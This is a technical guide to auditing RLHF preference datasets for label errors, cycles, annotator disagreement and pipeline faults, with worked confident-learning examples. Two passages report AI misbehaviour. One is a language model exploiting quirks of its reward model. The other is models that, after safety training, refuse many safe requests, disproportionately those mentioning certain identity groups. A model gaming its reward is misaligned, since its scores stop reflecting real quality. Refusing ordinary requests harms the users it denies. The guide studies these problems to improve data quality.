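# Auditing human preference datasets for label errors, cycles and annotator disagreement

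## Preference data and what an audit can find in it

A preference dataset records judgements about which of two AI responses is better. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Developers use these datasets to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which defines a good response by people's choices instead of a written rule. The people who label the pairs, called annotators, make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, but they also disagree with each other for good reasons. An auditor has to work out which of these explains a suspicious label, because a mistake needs correcting, unlike a reasonable disagreement.

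### How labels become scores

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, is an example of a common way to collect preference pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a crowdworker writes a message to a language model, picks one of two responses, and continues the conversation from there. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it did not screen them on the quality of their labels. When its own researchers later labelled a sample of about 320 pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

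The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with one extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their two scores. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then:

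P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. Then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that an annotator picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. For the same reason, as Wang, Dong and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2* (2024), the scores of responses to two different prompts are not comparable.

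Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the standard version, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares this version with several alternatives. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. Each label pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability of the response that the annotator did not pick, which is 0.27 for a label favouring A and 0.73 for one favouring B. So if A really is the better response, a wrong label at this point in training pushes almost three times as hard as a right one. A modest number of errors on clear-cut pairs can therefore do disproportionate harm.

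The scores reach the language model in two main ways. The developer can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score; Bai and colleagues most often generated 16. Or the developer can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely over many rounds of practice. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves.)

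Training a language model against a reward model favours whatever scores highly, including responses that score highly by mistake. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their preference pairs in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training a language model against only one of the two. The two reward models gave similar average scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks in that half of the data.

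### What a single score cannot represent

The Bradley–Terry formula often fits well on average. Bai and colleagues compared its predictions with choices held out from training and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. When the formula gave a response an 80% chance of being picked, annotators picked it about 80% of the time. But the formula cannot represent two patterns that matter to an auditor.

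Preference data can contain cycles, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. These responses form a circular triad, the smallest possible cycle. The model gives them scores *a*, *b* and *c*, and predicts that the response with the higher score wins more than half the time. For A to beat B and B to beat C, *a* must be greater than *b* and *b* greater than *c*. But then *a* is greater than *c*, so the model predicts that A beats C. A two-in-three preference also requires a gap of 0.69 between scores, and three such gaps add up to 2.08, whereas the gaps around any closed loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split for each pair, although annotators had a fairly clear preference in all three.

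Annotators can also disagree because they belong to groups with different preferences. If 70 of 100 annotators always want the short answer A and 30 always want the long answer B, the pooled share for A is 70%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. The gap is the same if all 100 barely care and each would pick A seven times in ten. The reward model treats the two populations identically, although in the first one 30 people get the answer they dislike every time. If the groups are equal in size, the gap is zero, as it would be for a near-tie, a pair of responses so close in quality that the label is almost a coin flip.

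Many developers make this worse by reducing several labels to a majority vote before training, which removes the 30 dissenters from the file. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which annotators split on 24% and 39% of pairs. Reward models trained on these datasets picked a winner about as decisively on the divided pairs as on the ones where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. A model with a separate score for each group could represent the split, but fitting one requires a way to tell the groups apart, and many public files offer none.

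### Why a label might look wrong

Zhang and colleagues' examples include a pair of responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. If a dataset marks the short response as chosen but an auditor would have picked the long one, there are at least six possible explanations.

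- A recording fault: the annotator picked the long response, and the software saved the choice the wrong way round.
- A slip: the annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button, and would withdraw the label on a second look.
- A near-tie: the two responses seemed about equally good, and the annotator had to pick one.
- No stable opinion: the annotator had no view at all (a non-attitude), or formed one on the spot from whatever stood out (a constructed preference), and might well choose differently tomorrow.
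- A different reading of the instructions: the annotator took "helpful" to mean quick to use, and the auditor took it to mean informative.
- A lasting difference in values or taste: the annotator prefers short answers and would make the same choice next month.

Only the recording fault and the slip are label errors in the strict sense. The last explanation falls under value pluralism, the view that people can reasonably hold different and lasting preferences, so no single label is correct for everyone.

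Researchers disagree about which explanations matter most. Zhang and colleagues read samples of divided pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to vague prompts or to individual taste in matters such as length and format. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels do not reflect any settled preference, and that the field has worked on combining labels while neglecting to ask what they measure. Both claims can be true, because Zhang and colleagues compared different people with each other, while Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's judgments with one another. Annotators may well differ in taste on some prompts and have no real opinion on others.

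### Which data each check needs

A single label is consistent with all six explanations, so an auditor needs more information to tell them apart. An auditor who has only the prompt, the two responses and the label can look for faults in the data pipeline and flag labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. Every other check depends on what the collectors recorded and released. Six public datasets show how much this varies.

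- HH-RLHF contains some 160,000 comparisons from chats with Anthropic's models, each with one crowdworker's choice.
- HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, has 10,681 prompts with two responses each; at least three people scored every response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and most also compared the two directly. (NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* followed in 2025.)
- MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, and, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, two experts with graduate degrees and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each one.
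- PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), records 1,500 people from 75 countries chatting with 21 language models and scoring the responses from 1 to 100.
- PluriHarms, the work of Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), has 150 prompts that the same 100 people rated for harm from 0 to 100; it contains no pairs of responses, but it is unusually rich in information about the raters.
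- UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, and its labels come from an AI model: Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and pairs come from comparing the scores.

| Data | Check that needs it | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref | PRISM | PluriHarms | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
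| Annotator identities | Finding careless individuals, or groups with different preferences | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | Yes | One AI model |
| Several labels per pair | Agreement between annotators | No | 3–5 | 4 | No | 100 per prompt | No |
| Three or more responses per prompt, compared with one another | Cycles | No | No | Rare at best | Scores only | No | Scores only |
| Repeated items | An annotator's agreement with their own earlier answer | No | No | No | A few, unplanned | Similar prompts only | No |
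| A tie or "both bad" option | Near-ties | No | "Neither valid", but no tie | Tie | Equal scores | Not applicable | Equal scores |
| Strength of preference | Separating weak choices from clear ones | Not in the file | Yes | Yes | Score gap | Harm rating only | Score gap |

PRISM and UltraFeedback have up to four responses per prompt, but preference pairs derived from their numerical scores cannot form cycles. If A scores 80, B scores 60 and C scores 40, the pairs will always rank A above B and B above C, even if the judgement behind the scores was inconsistent. An auditor therefore can't learn anything about consistency from finding no cycles in these pairs. MultiPref records direct comparisons, but it has only about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

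What an audit can find also depends on the version of the dataset. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref first came out with one combined label per item, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels. An auditor of HelpSteer2 should check whether the downloaded files include annotator identifiers, though these would help less than in PluriHarms. NVIDIA's vendor used about 1,000 annotators and rarely gave the same set of items to the same people, so there are few shared items on which to compare any two annotators.

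Repeated items are the scarcest kind of data. PRISM has some only because participants wrote their own prompts and occasionally received the same response to the same message twice. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to compare ratings of prompts with similar meanings but different wording. They chose these two datasets because more widely used ones lack even this much repetition. Even repeated items won't reveal that an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative", because the annotator will give the same answer every time. Finding that out takes several items that test the same quality, or an interview.

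Collectors also remove many close or disputed comparisons before publishing the data. Anthropic let workers rate how strongly they preferred a response, and dropped every comparison with the weakest rating. NVIDIA offered no tie option for the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2 because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then filtered out the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most and the 22% on which their labels averaged roughly zero. These choices are defensible for training a reward model, but they mean that an auditor sees pairs that look more clear-cut than the judgements people originally gave.

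UltraFeedback's labels reflect GPT-4's judgments rather than any person's values, but an auditor can still check them in two ways. One is to have people label a sample and compare their choices with GPT-4's. The other is to look for large gaps between two sets of GPT-4 scores. GPT-4 scored the four responses to each prompt side by side on each quality, and separately gave each response an overall rating on its own.

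HH-RLHF supports the fewest checks. In the public version, as Anthropic describes it, each line holds two texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected". An auditor cannot check a file with one anonymous label per pair and one pair per prompt for cycles, which require at least three responses to the same prompt, or for disagreement, which requires at least two annotators per pair. An auditor can still find labels that look improbable, but cannot tell from the file whether other people would have made the same choice. Finding out requires new labels, which could be collected by giving a random sample of the pairs to several annotators and showing some of the pairs to the same person twice.

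## Checking the data pipeline and reading a random sample

An audit should begin by checking for faults that a short script can find, because one bug can corrupt thousands of labels and distort every later statistic. People should then read a random sample of pairs. Reading is slower, but it gives a first estimate of how often the labels are wrong and shows what sort of responses the annotators had to choose between.

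### Six mechanical checks

| Fault | Symptom | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, opposite labels | A prompt and its two responses appear twice, with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped | One short script |
| Identical or blank responses | Both texts match, or one is empty | One more line in that script |
| Scale read backwards | In one source or batch, readers disagree with most labels | Reading about 50 pairs per source |
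| Contradictory fields | The chosen response has the lower rating, or a top score sits beside a harsh comment | One short script, if the file has ratings or comments |
| Preference for the first position | Annotators pick the response that appeared first clearly more than half the time | One count, if the file includes the display order |
| Truncated text | Responses stop mid-sentence, or many have exactly the same length | One short script, then a look at what it finds |

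Ordinary deduplication misses reversed pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which merges many public preference datasets, treats two entries as duplicates if the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response all match. Reversing a label swaps the two responses, so the entries no longer match. An auditor can find these pairs by sorting the two responses alphabetically before comparing entries, then listing the matches whose labels differ. Such a match doesn't prove a mistake, since two annotators may have judged the same pair differently, but hundreds from one batch would suggest a software fault. This check finds only exact repeats. As Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, contradictions between similar pairs need other methods.

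Identical responses are rare but easy to find. Liu, Yi and colleagues (*Elephant in the Room*, 2024) found 548 pairs with identical responses and 54 with an empty response among about 76,000 HH-RLHF training pairs. Song and colleagues kept all but 310 of 160,800 pairs as valid, so the count probably depends on the copy of the data and on details such as stray spaces. Identical responses do little harm when training a reward model, because they always receive the same score and training cannot change that. They do more harm in a test set. Accuracy is usually the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, so a pair of identical responses always counts as a miss. Liu and colleagues found 34 such pairs in a test set of about 5,100, which would cap any reward model's accuracy at 99.3%.

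HH-RLHF also shows how a scale can end up reversed. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task picked the more harmful response, but "chosen" in the published file means the less harmful one, so someone had to reverse those choices before release. If a developer forgets to do this, or does it twice, every label in that portion will be reversed. Reading 50 pairs from each source is usually enough to notice. A reader who agrees with 63% of the labels, as Anthropic's researchers did, would on average agree with 31 or 32 of the 50 in a correct file and 18 or 19 in a reversed one.

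Preference labels are also relative, so they don't show whether either response is safe in absolute terms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of responses in two datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where the label marks the safer of two responses, the chosen response was unsafe in 82% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the rejected response was safe in 87%. One rejected response refused to give out a senator's home address, while the chosen one asked what the question was. Neither figure is a rate of label errors, but a developer who takes "chosen" to mean "safe" will be wrong about most of PKU-SafeRLHF, and only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

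In datasets that come with ratings, contradictions between fields are the most informative sign of a problem. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) removes conversations whose labels conflict with other fields, and leaves out comparisons between responses with equal scores. Some versions of a dataset turn these ties into preferences anyway. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), GPT-4 frequently gave identical scores to the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback. *MAPES* (2026) drops UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response has a lower rating than the rejected one. Its filters kept about 36,000 of 55,000 pairs, but they also removed pairs with missing ratings or very long responses, so the share removed is not the contradiction rate. An auditor should count the pairs removed for each reason separately.

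Testing whether annotators favour the first response requires the order in which they saw the responses, which HH-RLHF's public file does not contain. If the software shuffled the order, the first response should win about half the time. In 10,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely push its share outside 49% to 51%. Suppose the share is 53% because some annotators always click the first response without reading, while the remaining choices split evenly. Careless clicks then make up 6% of the labels, since 6% plus half of the other 94% is 53%. About half of those clicks will happen to be right, so the rest make roughly 3% of the labels wrong. If the file identifies annotators, the count should also cover each one separately, since one careless person can have little effect on the average.

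The order of responses can affect careful people too. Yeh, Wang and colleagues warn in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025) that it may sway annotators more when the question is subjective. AI judges also have position biases, which can distort an audit. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to relabel HH-RLHF, their prompt template always put the chosen response first, so any tendency to favour the first response would have looked like agreement with the original label. An auditor should shuffle the order for both people and models.

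When a response is truncated, the meaning of its label depends on when the cut happened. One rejected response in HH-RLHF recommends some book-reading software and then breaks off after "But if". The label is a fair judgement of this text if the annotator saw it cut off, but if software cut it after the annotator had chosen, the label refers to words that are no longer there. Training software can create the same problem by trimming long inputs. If it cuts from the end, a long conversation may lose both responses and leave two identical texts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) drops every HH-RLHF pair over 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which avoids the problem but removes the longest conversations.

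*Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course of practical exercises, recommends putting checks like these into a routine that developers can rerun. It also advises splitting the data by prompt or conversation, so that closely related pairs don't end up in both the training and validation sets.

### The UltraFeedback scoring fault

Each response in UltraFeedback has an overall score and a critique written by GPT-4. In November 2023, developers at Argilla, which makes software for reviewing datasets, discovered that some of the worst responses had top scores. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a task description on GitHub, reports that scores of 1 or less had turned into high ones, often 10, somewhere in the pipeline. The derived dataset that Hugging Face used to train its Zephyr model contained the same error.

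The developers noticed the fault when they sorted the chosen responses by score and read the ones at the top, many of which were poor. They then displayed GPT-4's critiques alongside the responses. The critiques were highly negative, as dvilasuero recounts in the documentation for Notus, a language model that Argilla trained afterwards. The team found hundreds of cases this way and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

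A second developer searched the whole dataset by running the critiques through a model that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a critique classified as negative. The classifier made some mistakes, such as being 99% confident that a critique was positive when it said the response had "provided no output". The fault still showed up in the correlation between scores and how positive the critiques were. This was 0.35 among top-scoring responses with a score of 5 or more, but −0.60 among the 9,964 with a score of 9 or more, where higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques.

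A simpler check would probably have caught the fault before release. A script could have listed every response with an overall score of 9 or 10 but an average of 2 or less out of 5 across GPT-4's separate ratings on four qualities. This would not have required a language model to interpret the critiques, and an excellent response should almost never appear on the list. The check assumes that the fault did not affect the four ratings, as Argilla also assumed when it used them for its repair.

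For that repair, Argilla ignored the overall scores and rebuilt the labels from the average of the four ratings. The chosen response changed in about half of all cases. The 2,000 faulty examples are about 3% of UltraFeedback's prompts, so they can explain at most three of those fifty percentage points. The rest must come mainly from the switch to a different measure of quality, so the changes don't show that half the original labels were errors. The four responses to a prompt are often close in quality, and two slightly different measures will often pick different winners. For comparison, choosing a new winner at random from the four would have changed it 75% of the time.

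Notus, which Argilla trained on the rebuilt labels, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses. That result can't show how much the faulty scores had hurt, because the repair changed so many other labels as well. dvilasuero left open whether corrected overall scores would work better than the averaged ratings. (Averaging also decides how to trade helpfulness against other qualities, a choice of values that *Helpful or Safe?* examines.)

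### Reading a random sample

Sorting by score is a good way to find extreme cases, but it cannot show how common a fault is, as a random sample can. The two methods work best together. For example, a random sample of 160 UltraFeedback prompts would have contained only about five of the faulty examples, and a reader might have dismissed those as isolated mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues studied HH-RLHF with a sample of this size, drawing 80 pairs at random from the helpfulness portion and 80 from the harmlessness portion. Three members of their lab, all familiar with the dataset, relabelled every pair and wrote down their reasons. They could answer "chosen is better", "rejected is better", "both are good" or "both are bad", and the majority answer became the new label. They judged the rejected response better in 25% of pairs and both responses bad in another 25%. In under 5% of pairs, all three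 gave different answers. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.46, which the researchers describe as moderate.

An annotator who must choose between two bad responses may pick one almost at random, and a relabeller with the same forced choice would then contradict many of those labels. With an extra "both are bad" option, relabellers could distinguish these cases from poor judgement by the annotator.

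The researchers then identified six sources of label unreliability. They report each source's share separately for pairs on which the relabellers agreed poorly and for pairs in which the relabellers agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Example | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the annotator | A user wants date ideas besides board games; the chosen response offers more board games | 2% | 0% |
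| Subjective question, little context | What to see in San Diego, for a user whose tastes are unknown | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A clarifying question against a quick but imprecise answer | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people, one perhaps slightly better | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | Two sets of tips for robbing a neighbour | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | Neither response understands the user's joke | 4% | 36% |

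The table suggests that when careful readers disagree with each other about an HH-RLHF pair, the cause is usually a difference in taste or standards. It doesn't show that only 2% of the labels are mistakes, because neither column covers the "rejected is better" pairs as a group, which is where most mistakes should be. The share for mistakes also depends on a coding rule. If a relabeller left no note, the researchers usually assumed that the original mistake was too obvious to explain, which may sometimes have been wrong. Auditors who plan to classify reasons should require a short note for every pair.

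Auditors should hide the original label from the readers so that it cannot influence them. To measure agreement between readers, auditors should have at least two people read each pair.

### How many pairs to read

The 25% figure comes from only 160 pairs, so some of it may be luck. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 160, the margin is 6.7 percentage points, so the range is roughly 18% to 32%. At the same rate, the margin for either portion of 80 pairs alone would be about 9.5 points.

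Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. At an error rate near 25%, a margin of 5 points needs about 290 pairs, 3 points needs 800, 2 points needs 1,800, and 1 point needs 7,200. Liu and colleagues expected their annotators to spend an average of 20 seconds on each item. At that pace, three people could each read 800 pairs in a little over 13 hours of combined work, though writing notes would take much longer. If readers find no cases of a rare fault in *n* pairs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so finding none in 300 pairs suggests a rate under 1%.

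The formula assumes that every pair had the same chance of selection. The sample of 160 gave equal weight to the two portions of HH-RLHF, although helpfulness makes up about 73% of the dataset. Suppose the rejected response was better in 35% of harmlessness pairs and 15% of helpfulness pairs. A sample weighted equally would show 25%, but the rate for the whole dataset would be 0.27 × 35% + 0.73 × 15%, or about 20%. An auditor who samples portions separately should report each portion's rate, then weight the rates by portion size to get the overall rate.

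A larger sample also doesn't correct for the relabellers' own errors. If every pair has one right answer, 15% of the original labels are wrong, and the relabellers independently get 15% wrong as well, the two sets of labels will disagree on 25.5% of pairs (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. A contradiction rate of 25% is therefore compatible with an error rate of 15%, and many real pairs have no single right answer. Other ways of checking HH-RLHF give different figures. Song and colleagues, using an AI judge, found fault with 14.9% of randomly drawn labels.

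### Correct labels on poor responses

A label can be right even when both responses are bad. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) audits the content of HH-RLHF without challenging the crowdworkers' choices. The researchers read 400 conversations to develop categories, then classified a random sample of about 4,200 chosen conversations from the harmlessness portion.

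Only 11.8% of the chosen responses were acceptable, meaning that the model declined to help with something harmful or explained why it was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding the request, repeating it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the 11.8% is only about one percentage point. But the researchers classified the conversations themselves and labelled each one once, so we don't know how often another reader would have agreed.

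These figures look much worse than the 25% of pairs that Yeh and colleagues called "both are bad". Even if all 40 of those pairs came from the harmlessness portion, they would make up only half of it, whereas Chehbouni and colleagues found 88% of chosen responses there less than acceptable. Much of the gap could come from the two studies asking different questions. A relabeller can reasonably prefer a confused answer to a harmful one, so the pair doesn't count as "both are bad" even though the chosen response is still a poor example to learn from.

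To see what models learn from such data, the researchers took three older language models, chosen because they had no extensive safety training, and trained each once on the helpfulness portion alone and once on the full dataset. With the full dataset, GPT-2's refusals of unsafe requests rose from almost none to 61%, but its refusals of safe requests also rose, to 34%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%, often in replies saying that it hadn't understood. Because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", some of the apparent gain in safety may have come from counting these replies as refusals.

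The prompts were also unbalanced. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness portion, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness portion. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. To test whether the imbalance was responsible, the researchers removed every prompt that contained any of 50 identity terms. The overall refusal rate on safe requests fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose from 16% to 17% for Pythia. Correcting individual labels would not remove this imbalance, but an auditor can easily find it by counting identity terms in each portion of the data.

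## Finding likely label errors with confident learning

Reading a random sample shows roughly how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't locate the errors in the pairs nobody read. People can reread only a small part of a dataset as large as HH-RLHF, so they should start with the labels most likely to be wrong. Confident learning picks these out by comparing each label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on it. It also estimates how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, designed the method for data in which each item belongs to one category, such as animal photographs. Preference pairs need some rearranging before the method works on them, and near-ties can badly distort the result.

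### How the method works

Suppose a file contains nine pairs, each with a response A and a response B. The recorded label is A for five pairs and B for four.

The auditor begins with cross-validation, which means splitting the pairs into, say, four parts, training a model on three, using it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeating until every part has been predicted. Each prediction then comes from a model that wasn't trained on that pair. A model that was might have memorised the label, and would then reproduce it even if it was wrong. Any model that produces probabilities will work, but a reward model is the obvious choice for preference data because the Bradley–Terry formula turns its scores for the two responses into a probability. As with training and validation sets, all pairs from one prompt or conversation should stay in the same part.

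| Recorded label | Probability of A | Probability of B | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | Neither |
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |

The last column depends on two thresholds. The threshold for A is the average probability of A among the pairs labelled A, which is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 5, or 0.61. The threshold for B is the average probability of B among the pairs labelled B, which is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 4, or 0.60. A pair counts as A if its probability of A is at least 0.61, and as B if its probability of B is at least 0.60. If a pair passes both thresholds, it counts under the label with the higher probability. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one label. If the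 model gave inflated probabilities for A, the threshold for A would rise too.

The auditor then tabulates the recorded labels against these counts:

| Recorded label | Counted as A | Counted as B | Pairs with this label | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.75 and 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 and 3 |

Two pairs are likely label errors, the one labelled A that counts as B and the one labelled B that counts as A. The pair with a 0.45 probability of A is not flagged, because its 0.55 probability of B is below the threshold of 0.60. A cruder rule that flags every disagreement between model and label would also flag this pair, giving an estimated error rate of three in nine.

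The confident counts cover only eight of the nine pairs, so the next step rescales each row to match the number of pairs that actually have that label:

rescaled count = confident count × (pairs with this label / confident pairs with this label)

Row A has four confident pairs out of five, so its counts of 3 and 1 scale up to 3.75 and 1.25. Row B's counts already add up to its four pairs, so they don't change. The estimated number of errors is 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, or 25% of the nine pairs. This step assumes that pairs left out for low confidence contain errors at the same rate as the counted pairs with the same label. The 0.45 pair therefore adds a quarter of an error to the total, although it isn't counted as a likely error.

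The last step ranks the pairs by the probability the model gave the recorded label, lowest first. Here the order begins with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. The auditor can flag the pairs in the two error cells, or go down the ranking for each label until the number of flagged pairs matches the estimated number of errors. The second method can flag uncertain pairs. For example, if the estimate for row A had been two errors instead of 1.25, it would have flagged the 0.45 pair.

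Northcutt and colleagues compare several ranking rules, including one that uses the margin between the recorded label and the alternative. With only two labels, ranking by margin gives the same order as ranking by the recorded label's probability, so an auditor of preference pairs has fewer distinct rules to choose from. The calculation is also fast. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, cross-validation took an hour and finding the errors took less than a minute.

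### Why near-ties break the main assumption

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends on an item's true label and not on the particular item. This is often reasonable for photographs. The method allows for people mistaking leopards for jaguars far more often than for bathtubs, but it assumes that every leopard photograph is equally likely to be labelled "jaguar". Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the method can find every error exactly, even with imperfect predictions, as long as the predictions fall on the right side of the thresholds. In the nine-pair example, a probability of 0.65 would have flagged the fifth pair just as well as 0.80 did. For pairs in random order, the proof also requires that fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

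In preference data, the true label records only which position holds the better response. The assumption therefore implies that annotators are as likely to pick the wrong response when the other is much better as when the two are nearly equal. Two examples in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show how unlikely this is. In one pair, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Almost any careful annotator would get the first pair right, but annotators could easily split on the second.

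To measure the effect of ignoring this difference, Pan and colleagues added simulated errors to three datasets, at rates that varied by item, and then trained reward models with a correction for the errors. The reward model explained 34% of the variation in the clean HelpSteer labels when the correction estimated a separate error rate for each item, and 10% when it used a single rate for all items. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 80% and 69%. These results probably overstate the problem, because the researchers designed the errors to vary by item. They also used labels on single responses, not on pairs.

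Confident learning can mistake near-ties for label errors. Suppose a file contains no slips or recording faults, and 60% of annotators would pick the slightly better response in every pair. A perfectly calibrated model gives that response a probability of 0.60. The model therefore assigns 0.60 to 60% of the recorded labels and 0.40 to the rest, so the threshold is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Every prediction of 0.60 passes, so no pair is in the uncertain zone, and confident learning estimates an error rate of 40%. It would give the same result for a file of clear-cut pairs in which a software fault had reversed 40% of the labels at random.

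Now suppose only half of the pairs are near-ties, with 55% of annotators picking the better response, while 95% pick it in the other half. The clear-cut pairs raise the threshold to about 0.71. The near-ties fall well below it and aren't counted in any cell, so the estimated error rate is 5%. Whether an honest choice on a close pair counts as an error thus depends on the other pairs in the dataset. In the nine-pair example, the 0.45 pair wasn't counted as an error because the model's predictions for most of the others were much more confident.

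Northcutt and colleagues had the same problem with Amazon product reviews. They removed the two-star and four-star reviews before testing the method, because these are hard to tell from one-star and five-star reviews and could have inflated the error count. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref record how strongly annotators preferred a response, so an auditor can similarly leave out the weakest preferences. The estimated error rate will then apply only to the remaining pairs. Anthropic already removed the weakest preferences from HH-RLHF, but many close pairs may remain, since a single crowdworker can feel strongly about a pair on which others would disagree. *Advanced Confident Learning*, an MIT lecture on the method (2024), makes the broader point that hard examples often have no good "true" label.

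Even a model's confident predictions may not be reliable enough on preference data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, to predict which response people preferred. Keeping only the confident predictions barely improved the accuracy of the resulting labels. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose responses were similar in length, which the paper describes as the most subjective pairs. The probe was poorly calibrated, so a good reward model might do better, but an auditor should check this before relying on the thresholds.

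### Adapting the method to preference pairs

A file that stores only "chosen" and "rejected" responses has just one class, because the chosen response wins every pair. A model that always reads the chosen response first could learn to predict "first" and match the label on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. The auditor should therefore randomly assign the two responses in each pair to A and B, and record which one was chosen. The auditor must do this before cross-validation and should save the order so that others can reproduce the result.

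After the coin flips, classes A and B are symmetric. If a reward model scores each response separately, swapping the responses only swaps the two probabilities. The thresholds and error rates can then differ between A and B only by chance, so the table reduces to a single label-flip rate for the file.

An alternative is to include every pair in both orders, keeping both copies in the same cross-validation fold. This makes the mirroring exact, so the average probability of the recorded choice can serve as the only threshold. In the nine-pair example, that threshold is 0.606. The recorded choice passes it in five pairs and the opposite choice passes it in two, so the estimated error rate is two in seven, or 29%. This differs from the earlier 25% mainly because the pair with a probability of 0.60 now falls just short of the threshold. One such pair won't matter in a file of thousands, but it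 could in a small group.

If the file records the order in which annotators saw the responses, the auditor should also run the method with the responses in that order. A difference between the two error rates can then reveal a position bias. In the earlier example, careless clicks on the first response made up 6% of the labels. If the other labels contain no mistakes, 6% of the labels will be wrong when the second response is better, and none will be wrong when the first is better. The model must score each response separately, or it may learn the annotators' bias and reproduce their mistakes.

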